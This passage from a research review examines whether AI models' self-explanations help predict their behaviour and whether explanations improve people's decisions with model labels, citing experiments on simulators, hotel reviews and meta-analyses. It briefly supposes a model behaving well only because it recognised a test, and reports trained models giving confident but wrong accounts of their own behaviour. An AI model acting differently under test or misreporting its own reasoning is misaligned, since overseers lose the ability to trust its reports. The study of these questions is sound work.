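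### Behaviour that nobody expected

In their main experiment, Karvonen and colleagues studied mistakes and other odd behaviour in ordinary use. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, and had another model flag anything unexpected. An automated investigator then changed parts of the prompt to find the cause.

For example, an investigator asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 when the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b". The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake.

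Each investigation produced some true and some false claims that a certain change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Simulators, again language models, judged whether each claim was true. In the baseline condition they saw the whole conversation, and in the other they also saw the model's explanation of what it had done.

Explanations from the two untrained Qwen models didn't improve any of the five simulators' predictions. The researchers then trained both models on the investigators' reports, which list tested causes and the experiments used to test them. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate than when they read only the conversation. These explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

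Training worked better on a narrower task, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether a change would matter. Both models became much more accurate, even on kinds of prompts they hadn't been trained on. But they only matched Opus 4.8, which read the conversation and had no special training.

Looking inside the models didn't help the simulators either. Opus 4.8 judged claims about Gemma using three tools that read internal values, including a sparse autoencoder. It rated a true claim as more likely than a false one 81.4% of the time from the conversation alone and between 80.8% and 81.2% of the time with the tools, where guessing would give 50%. The tools' output often included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. One tool describes internal values in words, and its descriptions presented the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims.

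### Written reasoning against highlighted text

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared language models' own explanations with feature attributions. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The researchers put attributions into words with sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the text with the highest weights.

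The table gives the change in how many of 1,204 answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Model's reasons, given after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
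| Attribution, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Chains of thought helped by far the most. Reasons written after the answer helped less than quoting the most influential sentence, and rewriting an attribution in smoother language removed most of its benefit.

Chains of thought seem to have helped mainly because they describe what the passage does and doesn't contain, so the large gain from them doesn't necessarily mean that they reveal how a model decides. When GPT-5-mini read Llama's chains of thought to predict the other two models, it still gained 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of the gain for Llama itself. In one example, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. This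 leaks the right answer to the follow-up question, which any competent model would probably give.

In the earlier experiment with yes-or-no questions, chains of thought had no advantage over reasons given after the answer. Those questions relied on general knowledge, so there was no passage for a chain of thought to clarify.

### When the simulator doesn't need the explanation

Language models are cheap substitutes for human participants, but they may predict another model's answers by doing the task themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* with text classifiers, including one that sorts biographies by profession. The study used the same kind of test as work on self-explanations, although the explanations came from attribution methods, internal concepts and another language model.

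Half the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators scored over 70% after seeing only the task description and category names, without any of the classifier's outputs or explanations. To score 70%, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The simulators probably matched this many because the same texts are hard for both.

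Adding explanations made only a small difference. Three of the four simulators improved slightly, most clearly on hard tasks such as distinguishing anger from annoyance. The quality of the explanation also mattered little. For dentists, one method produced the concept "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", and another produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the label, but both methods averaged 71.2% on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

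Replacing the category names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on stops simulators from relying on their own knowledge, but it also lets an explanation score well just by revealing which number stands for which profession. The researchers invented a useless explanation that only names the predicted category, such as "surgeon", and it beat all the real methods this way.

These results come from simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no chain of thought, so stronger simulators may use explanations better. The results still affect how to interpret the experiments without human participants. Mayne and colleagues compared predictions with and without explanations, so a simulator's own skill at the task can't alone account for the gains from adding explanations. But an explanation can improve that skill, and much of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation.

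It is also ambiguous when explanations don't improve a simulator's predictions, since the simulator may have ignored useful information. This is less likely to be why the explanations of odd behaviour didn't help, because the strong simulators changed their predictions after reading the trained models' explanations and became less accurate.

None of these experiments shows how much people would gain. People may miss things a language model would pick up, or rely on explanations it would ignore. The one study here that tested both found a gain of 2 points for people and 15 to 30 for models.

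### Why the studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A patient's description lists a few features, and the next patient differs in only one or two of them, so an explanation that mentions age and blood pressure has a good chance of including whatever changed. In a long conversation, any phrase could be the cause, and the investigators looked for behaviour that a reader wouldn't expect.

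The kind of cause may also matter. If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, their explanations should work best when they decide for reasons that people would normally give. Age is a normal reason to suspect heart disease, but few people would say that they chose a television show because it came first in a list, or changed their verdict because of somebody else's opinion. This can't be the only factor, because in the income data, predictors were more often misled when education or occupation had changed, which are ordinary reasons, while changes in race or sex made no difference.

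The baselines also differ. The predictors in the patient experiment saw only a one-word answer before the explanation. The simulators predicting odd behaviour saw the model's full response, which can show where it went wrong. Opus 4.8 already did far better than chance from the response alone, so there was less for an explanation to add.

Stronger simulators need explanations less. Hong and Roth's weaker judge gained twice as much from them as the stronger one, and the trained explanations of odd behaviour helped only weak simulators. The five predictors in the patient experiment were not the strongest models available, and the paper acknowledges that better ones might gain less because they start from a higher baseline, or more because they extract more from each explanation.

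All these tests use changes that somebody can make to the input, so running the model again would be more reliable than asking it. An explanation would be most valuable where no such check is possible, for example when a developer suspects that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Simulation studies can't directly measure how faithful explanations are in those cases, because there is no observed answer to compare them with.

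## Do people decide better when explanations are added to labels?

An explanation that doesn't help a loan officer predict the model's labels could still improve the officer's decisions, for example by drawing attention to a debt the officer had overlooked. To test this, researchers run experiments in which everyone sees the label but only some people see an explanation.

### Hotel reviews with different kinds of help

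*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* describes one such experiment. Lai and Tan asked people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. The model, which adds up a weight for each word, classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Participants saw three practice examples and then judged 20 reviews, earning 5 cents for each review and 2 cents more for each right answer. Each group of 80 people received a different kind of help.

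| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights, using darker shades for larger weights. It didn't show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive".

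Explanations improved accuracy little when the label wasn't shown. Highlighted words raised accuracy slightly but significantly above the unaided group's, while similar reviews didn't raise it significantly. The gain from highlighting may have depended on the practice examples. One participant noticed that a deceptive example was full of "my" and "I" and looked for the same words in other reviews.

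Seeing the label improved people's accuracy by almost 11 points, and adding the heatmap improved it by almost 11 more. But anyone who copied every label would have scored 87%, so every group that saw labels lost accuracy by overruling the model.

### Where the heatmap's gain came from

A heatmap could improve decisions in two ways. It could help people notice when the label is wrong, or it could simply persuade them to follow the label more often. Suppose someone follows the label at a rate t, whether or not it is right. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong label gives the right answer, so this person's expected accuracy is

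0.87t + 0.13(1 − t) = 0.13 + 0.74t

People with the heatmap followed 78.7% of the labels. If they had picked which labels to follow at random, the formula gives an accuracy of 71.2%, and they scored 72.5%. Noticing the model's mistakes can therefore account for only about 1 point. The label-only group scored 61.9%, which matches following about 66% of the labels at random. Following more labels, 78.7% instead of 66%, therefore accounts for about 9 of the 10.6 points the heatmap added.

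The same figures reveal how often the heatmap group followed right and wrong labels. If c is the rate for right labels and w is the rate for wrong ones, then

reliance = 0.87c + 0.13w = 0.787

accuracy = 0.87c + 0.13(1 − w) = 0.725

Solving for c and w shows that the group followed about 79% of the right labels (c) and 74% of the wrong ones (w). Lai and Tan report that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Following a wrong label is called over-reliance.

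Another group saw a heatmap that highlighted random words, yet they followed 73.4% of the labels, significantly more than people who saw only the label. The real heatmap raised reliance further, which suggests that people found something meaningful in the highlighted words. Oddly, the random heatmap group followed right labels significantly more often than wrong ones, but the real heatmap group didn't.

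Lai and Tan also gave some participants false statements about the model's accuracy. Lowering the claimed accuracy from 87% to 50% reduced reliance only a little. People who were told that the model was 50% accurate still did significantly better than people who saw the label alone, although a label that is right half the time is no better than guessing on a task with two answers. Many people apparently treated any percentage as a recommendation. When the statement added that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times", reliance dropped by about 10%, and the advantage over the label alone was no longer significant.

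### When persuasion improves accuracy

Following more of the model's labels helped in this experiment because the model was much more accurate than the participants. When there are only two possible answers and a person and a model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose an officer and a model are each right on 80 of 100 applications, and both are right on 65. They disagree on 30 applications, and each is right on 15 of those. If an explanation persuades the officer to follow the model more often, regardless of which of them is right, the officer's decisions won't improve on average. They will get worse if the officer is more accurate than the model.

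Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in eight earlier experiments with explanations, the model was more accurate than people, and people working with the model never beat the model alone. For their own study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

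People and the model together did better than either alone in every condition. The earlier experiments had not found this complementary performance. But adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing just the label and the model's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Because the comparison group also saw the model's confidence, the study doesn't test explanations against the label alone.

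In a pilot with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues highlighted either only the words that supported the predicted label or the words that supported each of the two possible labels. Participants over-relied on the model less when they saw highlights for both labels. Someone who sees only the highlighted praise at the start of a review may miss the complaint at the end. However, participants were more accurate overall when the highlights supported only the predicted label.

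Guo and colleagues reanalysed the hotel experiment and the two sentiment tasks with their framework for measuring the value of explanations. On hotel reviews, heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points, similar reviews by 8 and random heatmaps by 7. All three 95% confidence intervals are above zero. On the sentiment tasks, the estimates for four kinds of explanation ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

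Guo and colleagues trace the difference between the tasks to how well people could already do without explanations. In the hotel task, people's decisions captured only about a fifth of the value an ideal decision-maker could get from the reviews, which left a lot to gain. In the sentiment tasks, people's judgements already contained nearly all the information about the right answer that the explanations could provide. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted the sentiment result by first testing people without explanations.

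This account explains the random heatmaps less well. They contained no information about the reviews but still raised accuracy by 7 points. They made people follow the label more often, which was enough to improve accuracy because the model was right 87% of the time. They might also have made people read more carefully.

### Teaching people the patterns first

People might use highlights better if they learned beforehand what the highlighted words meant. Lai, Liu and Tan tested this in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), using the same hotel reviews in three experiments with 480 people each.

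In the first experiment, some participants read guidelines based on earlier research, for example that invented reviews tend to mention husbands and vacations and use superlatives, while genuine ones more often describe the bathroom or the location. Other participants studied ten reviews with the words the model associated with deception marked in red and those it associated with genuine reviews in green. Everybody then judged 20 new reviews without help.

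People were about 60% accurate after the tutorials, compared with over 85% for the model. Only the guidelines and a set of randomly chosen examples produced a significant improvement over no training. About 90% of the people who took a tutorial combining guidelines and carefully selected examples called it useful, although its advantage over no training wasn't significant.

In the second experiment, everyone took this combined tutorial and then received different kinds of help while judging new reviews. Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%, while highlights in a single colour made no significant difference. Adding the predicted label to the red and green highlights didn't help significantly, and neither did adding the guidelines or a statement of the model's accuracy.

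Lai and colleagues welcome this result because people could decide fairly well without being told the model's answer. But the colours of the highlights nearly reveal that answer. If most of the dark highlights in a review are red, the model probably labelled it deceptive. Participants may therefore have been inferring the label from the colours instead of judging the review using the patterns they had learned.

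The third experiment compared highlights from the simple model (86.3% accurate) with highlights from BERT (90.9% accurate). People did better with the simple model's highlights, with or without training, so a more accurate model doesn't necessarily provide more useful explanations.

The researchers also asked 16 engineering students to think aloud while they worked. All 12 who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why particular words counted as deceptive or genuine. One said they "can't seem to find a rhyme or reason" for the colours. Seven of the 12 simply memorised words or matched patterns, for example by treating "Chicago" as a sign of deception. That could mislead them in a review of a New York hotel, where a comparison with Chicago could be a specific detail that a genuine guest would mention.

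### Income, age and brain scans

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, reports the most direct test of adding an explanation to a label. The researchers divided 300 people among groups that saw no prediction, a label, or a label with an Anchor explanation. An Anchor explanation gives a condition that nearly guarantees the model's label. Each person judged 50 cases and learned the right answer after each one. Some participants predicted incomes from census records, for which the model was about 84% accurate. Others predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, for which it was about 69% accurate.

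Adding explanations to labels made no significant difference on either task. When people predicted incomes, labels significantly improved their accuracy with or without explanations. When they predicted reoffending, neither labels alone nor labels with explanations had a significant effect. People were right 63.7% of the time without help, so even copying every label would have raised their accuracy by only about 5 points. People followed right labels more often than wrong ones, and explanations didn't significantly change this. The researchers chose groups of 50 to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small benefit.

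Alufaisan and colleagues found two earlier studies in which an explanation improved decisions more than a prediction alone. One is the hotel experiment, and in the other, participants answered questions about the fat content of meals. The model was far better than people at both tasks, which fits the idea that explanations help by making people rely on the model more. But a large gap in accuracy isn't enough, because the model in the apartment-price experiments was also much more accurate than the participants, and seeing its formula didn't improve their price estimates.

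In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested how obviously bad explanations affect people's decisions. They asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. The same model supplied every prediction, which was a number rather than a label, but the saliency maps came from different sources.

| What participants saw besides the photograph | Average error in years |
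|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the model's own saliency map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and a map from a model trained to rely on backgrounds | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI introduced as "Pat", with a picture | 8.0 |

None of the maps changed accuracy significantly compared with the prediction alone. The study had enough participants to reliably detect a one-year difference, but it could easily have missed the 0.4-year difference between the accurate map and no map. Introducing the model as Pat reduced the average error as much as the accurate map did, even though the name revealed nothing about how the model worked.

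People didn't take the bad maps as a warning. They rated how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations were on a seven-point scale, giving 4.71 to random maps that mostly highlighted the background and 5.37 to the real ones. One participant noticed that the model seemed bad at finding the face but accepted its predictions because the ages sounded right. That may have been sensible, since the predictions were equally accurate whichever map appeared. But if a model did rely on the background, the same reasoning would lead people to accept its mistakes.

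Experts seem to behave similarly. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The last increase wasn't significant. The three conditions came one after another, so practice could also have contributed to the gains.

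Experts can also make worse decisions with a bad model. *An Exploratory Study* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when the researchers deliberately biased an AI against groups such as elderly or obese patients.

### Explanations written to persuade

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o predicted whether students would pass a class and whether people earned more than a certain income. For each case, it gave its prediction and then a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The 320 participants saw 20 cases each, either with one of these explanations or with the label alone.

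Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Only the neutral explanations significantly increased reliance compared with the label-only group, although the researchers had expected reliance to keep rising with persuasiveness. Reliance was also higher with the somewhat persuasive explanations, though not quite significantly, and it tapered off with the extreme ones. Participants may have found those too pushy to be convincing.

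Marusich and colleagues then examined why relying more on the model hadn't made people more accurate. People who saw only the label were fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. Among people who saw only the label, 30% were more accurate than the model on their own 20 cases, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% in the two persuasive groups, but this difference could be due to chance.

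Accuracy was also insensitive to changes in reliance in this experiment. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 70% of the time, so someone who followed a fraction t of them, regardless of whether they were right, would score 0.3 + 0.4t. Increasing t by 5 percentage points would raise accuracy by only 2 points, which is hard to detect with 20 cases per person. The unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't rule out small benefits or harms.

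### What the meta-analyses compare

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known meta-analysis on this subject. It combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. One experiment can produce several effect sizes because it can compare several groups or measure performance in several ways. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe the meta-analysis as covering 370 studies.

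People with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. The effect size here is the difference between two average scores, divided by how much individual scores vary. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results.

The relative ability of people and AI mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy (73%) for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people were 81%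 accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This fits the theoretical result that people need some knowledge of the task to catch a model's mistakes.

The analysis of explanations mostly compared different experiments, and those with explanations may also differ from those without in their tasks, participants and models. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues comes closer to testing what explanations add to labels. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary of it, people often decide no better with explanations based on features or rules than with the prediction alone.

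For a newer meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. This time, however, the improvement over people alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation.

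This is weak evidence that adding an explanation to a label improves decisions. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, so few of its experiments are likely to resemble a loan officer reading the label "refuse". It measured improvement over people who had no AI at all, and an explanation can increase that improvement just by making people more likely to follow a good model. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the result exploratory, because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and those characteristics often occur together.

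### Did the participants decide badly?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that most of these experiments can't show that people are irrational about AI. To show that a decision was flawed, an experiment has to give participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. Participants need to know how the researchers will score their answers, and they need some idea of how the information on the screen is related to the right answer.

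Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast hasn't made a mistake if it stays dry. Researchers should compare the choice with the best one given the forecast, not the best one given the weather that followed.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition.

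By this standard, the label-only group in the hotel experiment didn't necessarily decide badly. They knew they would earn a bonus for each right answer, but nobody told them how accurate the model was, and three practice examples couldn't have shown them. So they couldn't have known that copying every label would have earned them the most. People who read that the model was 87% accurate had more reason to copy it, but they scored 12 points lower than the model.

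The criticism doesn't undermine the basic comparison. When researchers assign people to displays at random, a difference in accuracy between the groups is evidence about the displays, even if nobody can say what an ideal participant would have done. But the results apply only to the measure the researchers chose. Most of these experiments counted all mistakes equally, which a hospital screening for tumours wouldn't do.

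### When a label alone might be enough

Showing only the label saves time. In the experiment on guessing ages, people took 5.2 seconds per photograph with just the prediction and 5.9 seconds with the accurate saliency map. In the experiment on persuasion, people took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations. Timing began only once the whole explanation had appeared on the screen, so the full delay was even longer. An extra fraction of a second per decision adds up for someone who checks thousands of posts, though it doesn't matter to an officer who handles 20 loan applications a day.

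A label without an explanation is also less persuasive, which is useful when the model is no better than the person using it. An explanation can make a wrong label look well supported, and in several of these experiments people followed wrong labels more often when they came with an explanation. If officers already tend to accept whatever label the model gives, a more convincing display is likely to strengthen that tendency.

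The main argument against showing only the label is that people may ignore a good model. Participants in the hotel experiment lost 25 points of accuracy this way. A heatmap recovered part of the loss, but one sentence about the model's accuracy recovered slightly more. Information about the model's uncertainty may also help. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 study, in which this information improved decisions compared with a prediction alone. A bank that wants officers to make better use of its model could therefore try showing them its accuracy or uncertainty before adding an explanation.

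Showing only a label can also be legally inadequate. Lai and Tan quote a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that judges must "be made aware of the limitations of risk assessment tools", and a judge who sees only the label "high risk" does not learn those limitations.

Explanations are most likely to help people notice mistakes when they can check the reasons against what they already know. Even then, the results vary with the task. Marusich and colleagues mention an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms. If the aim is to teach people about the subject, the nutrition experiment suggests giving them the explanation without the label.
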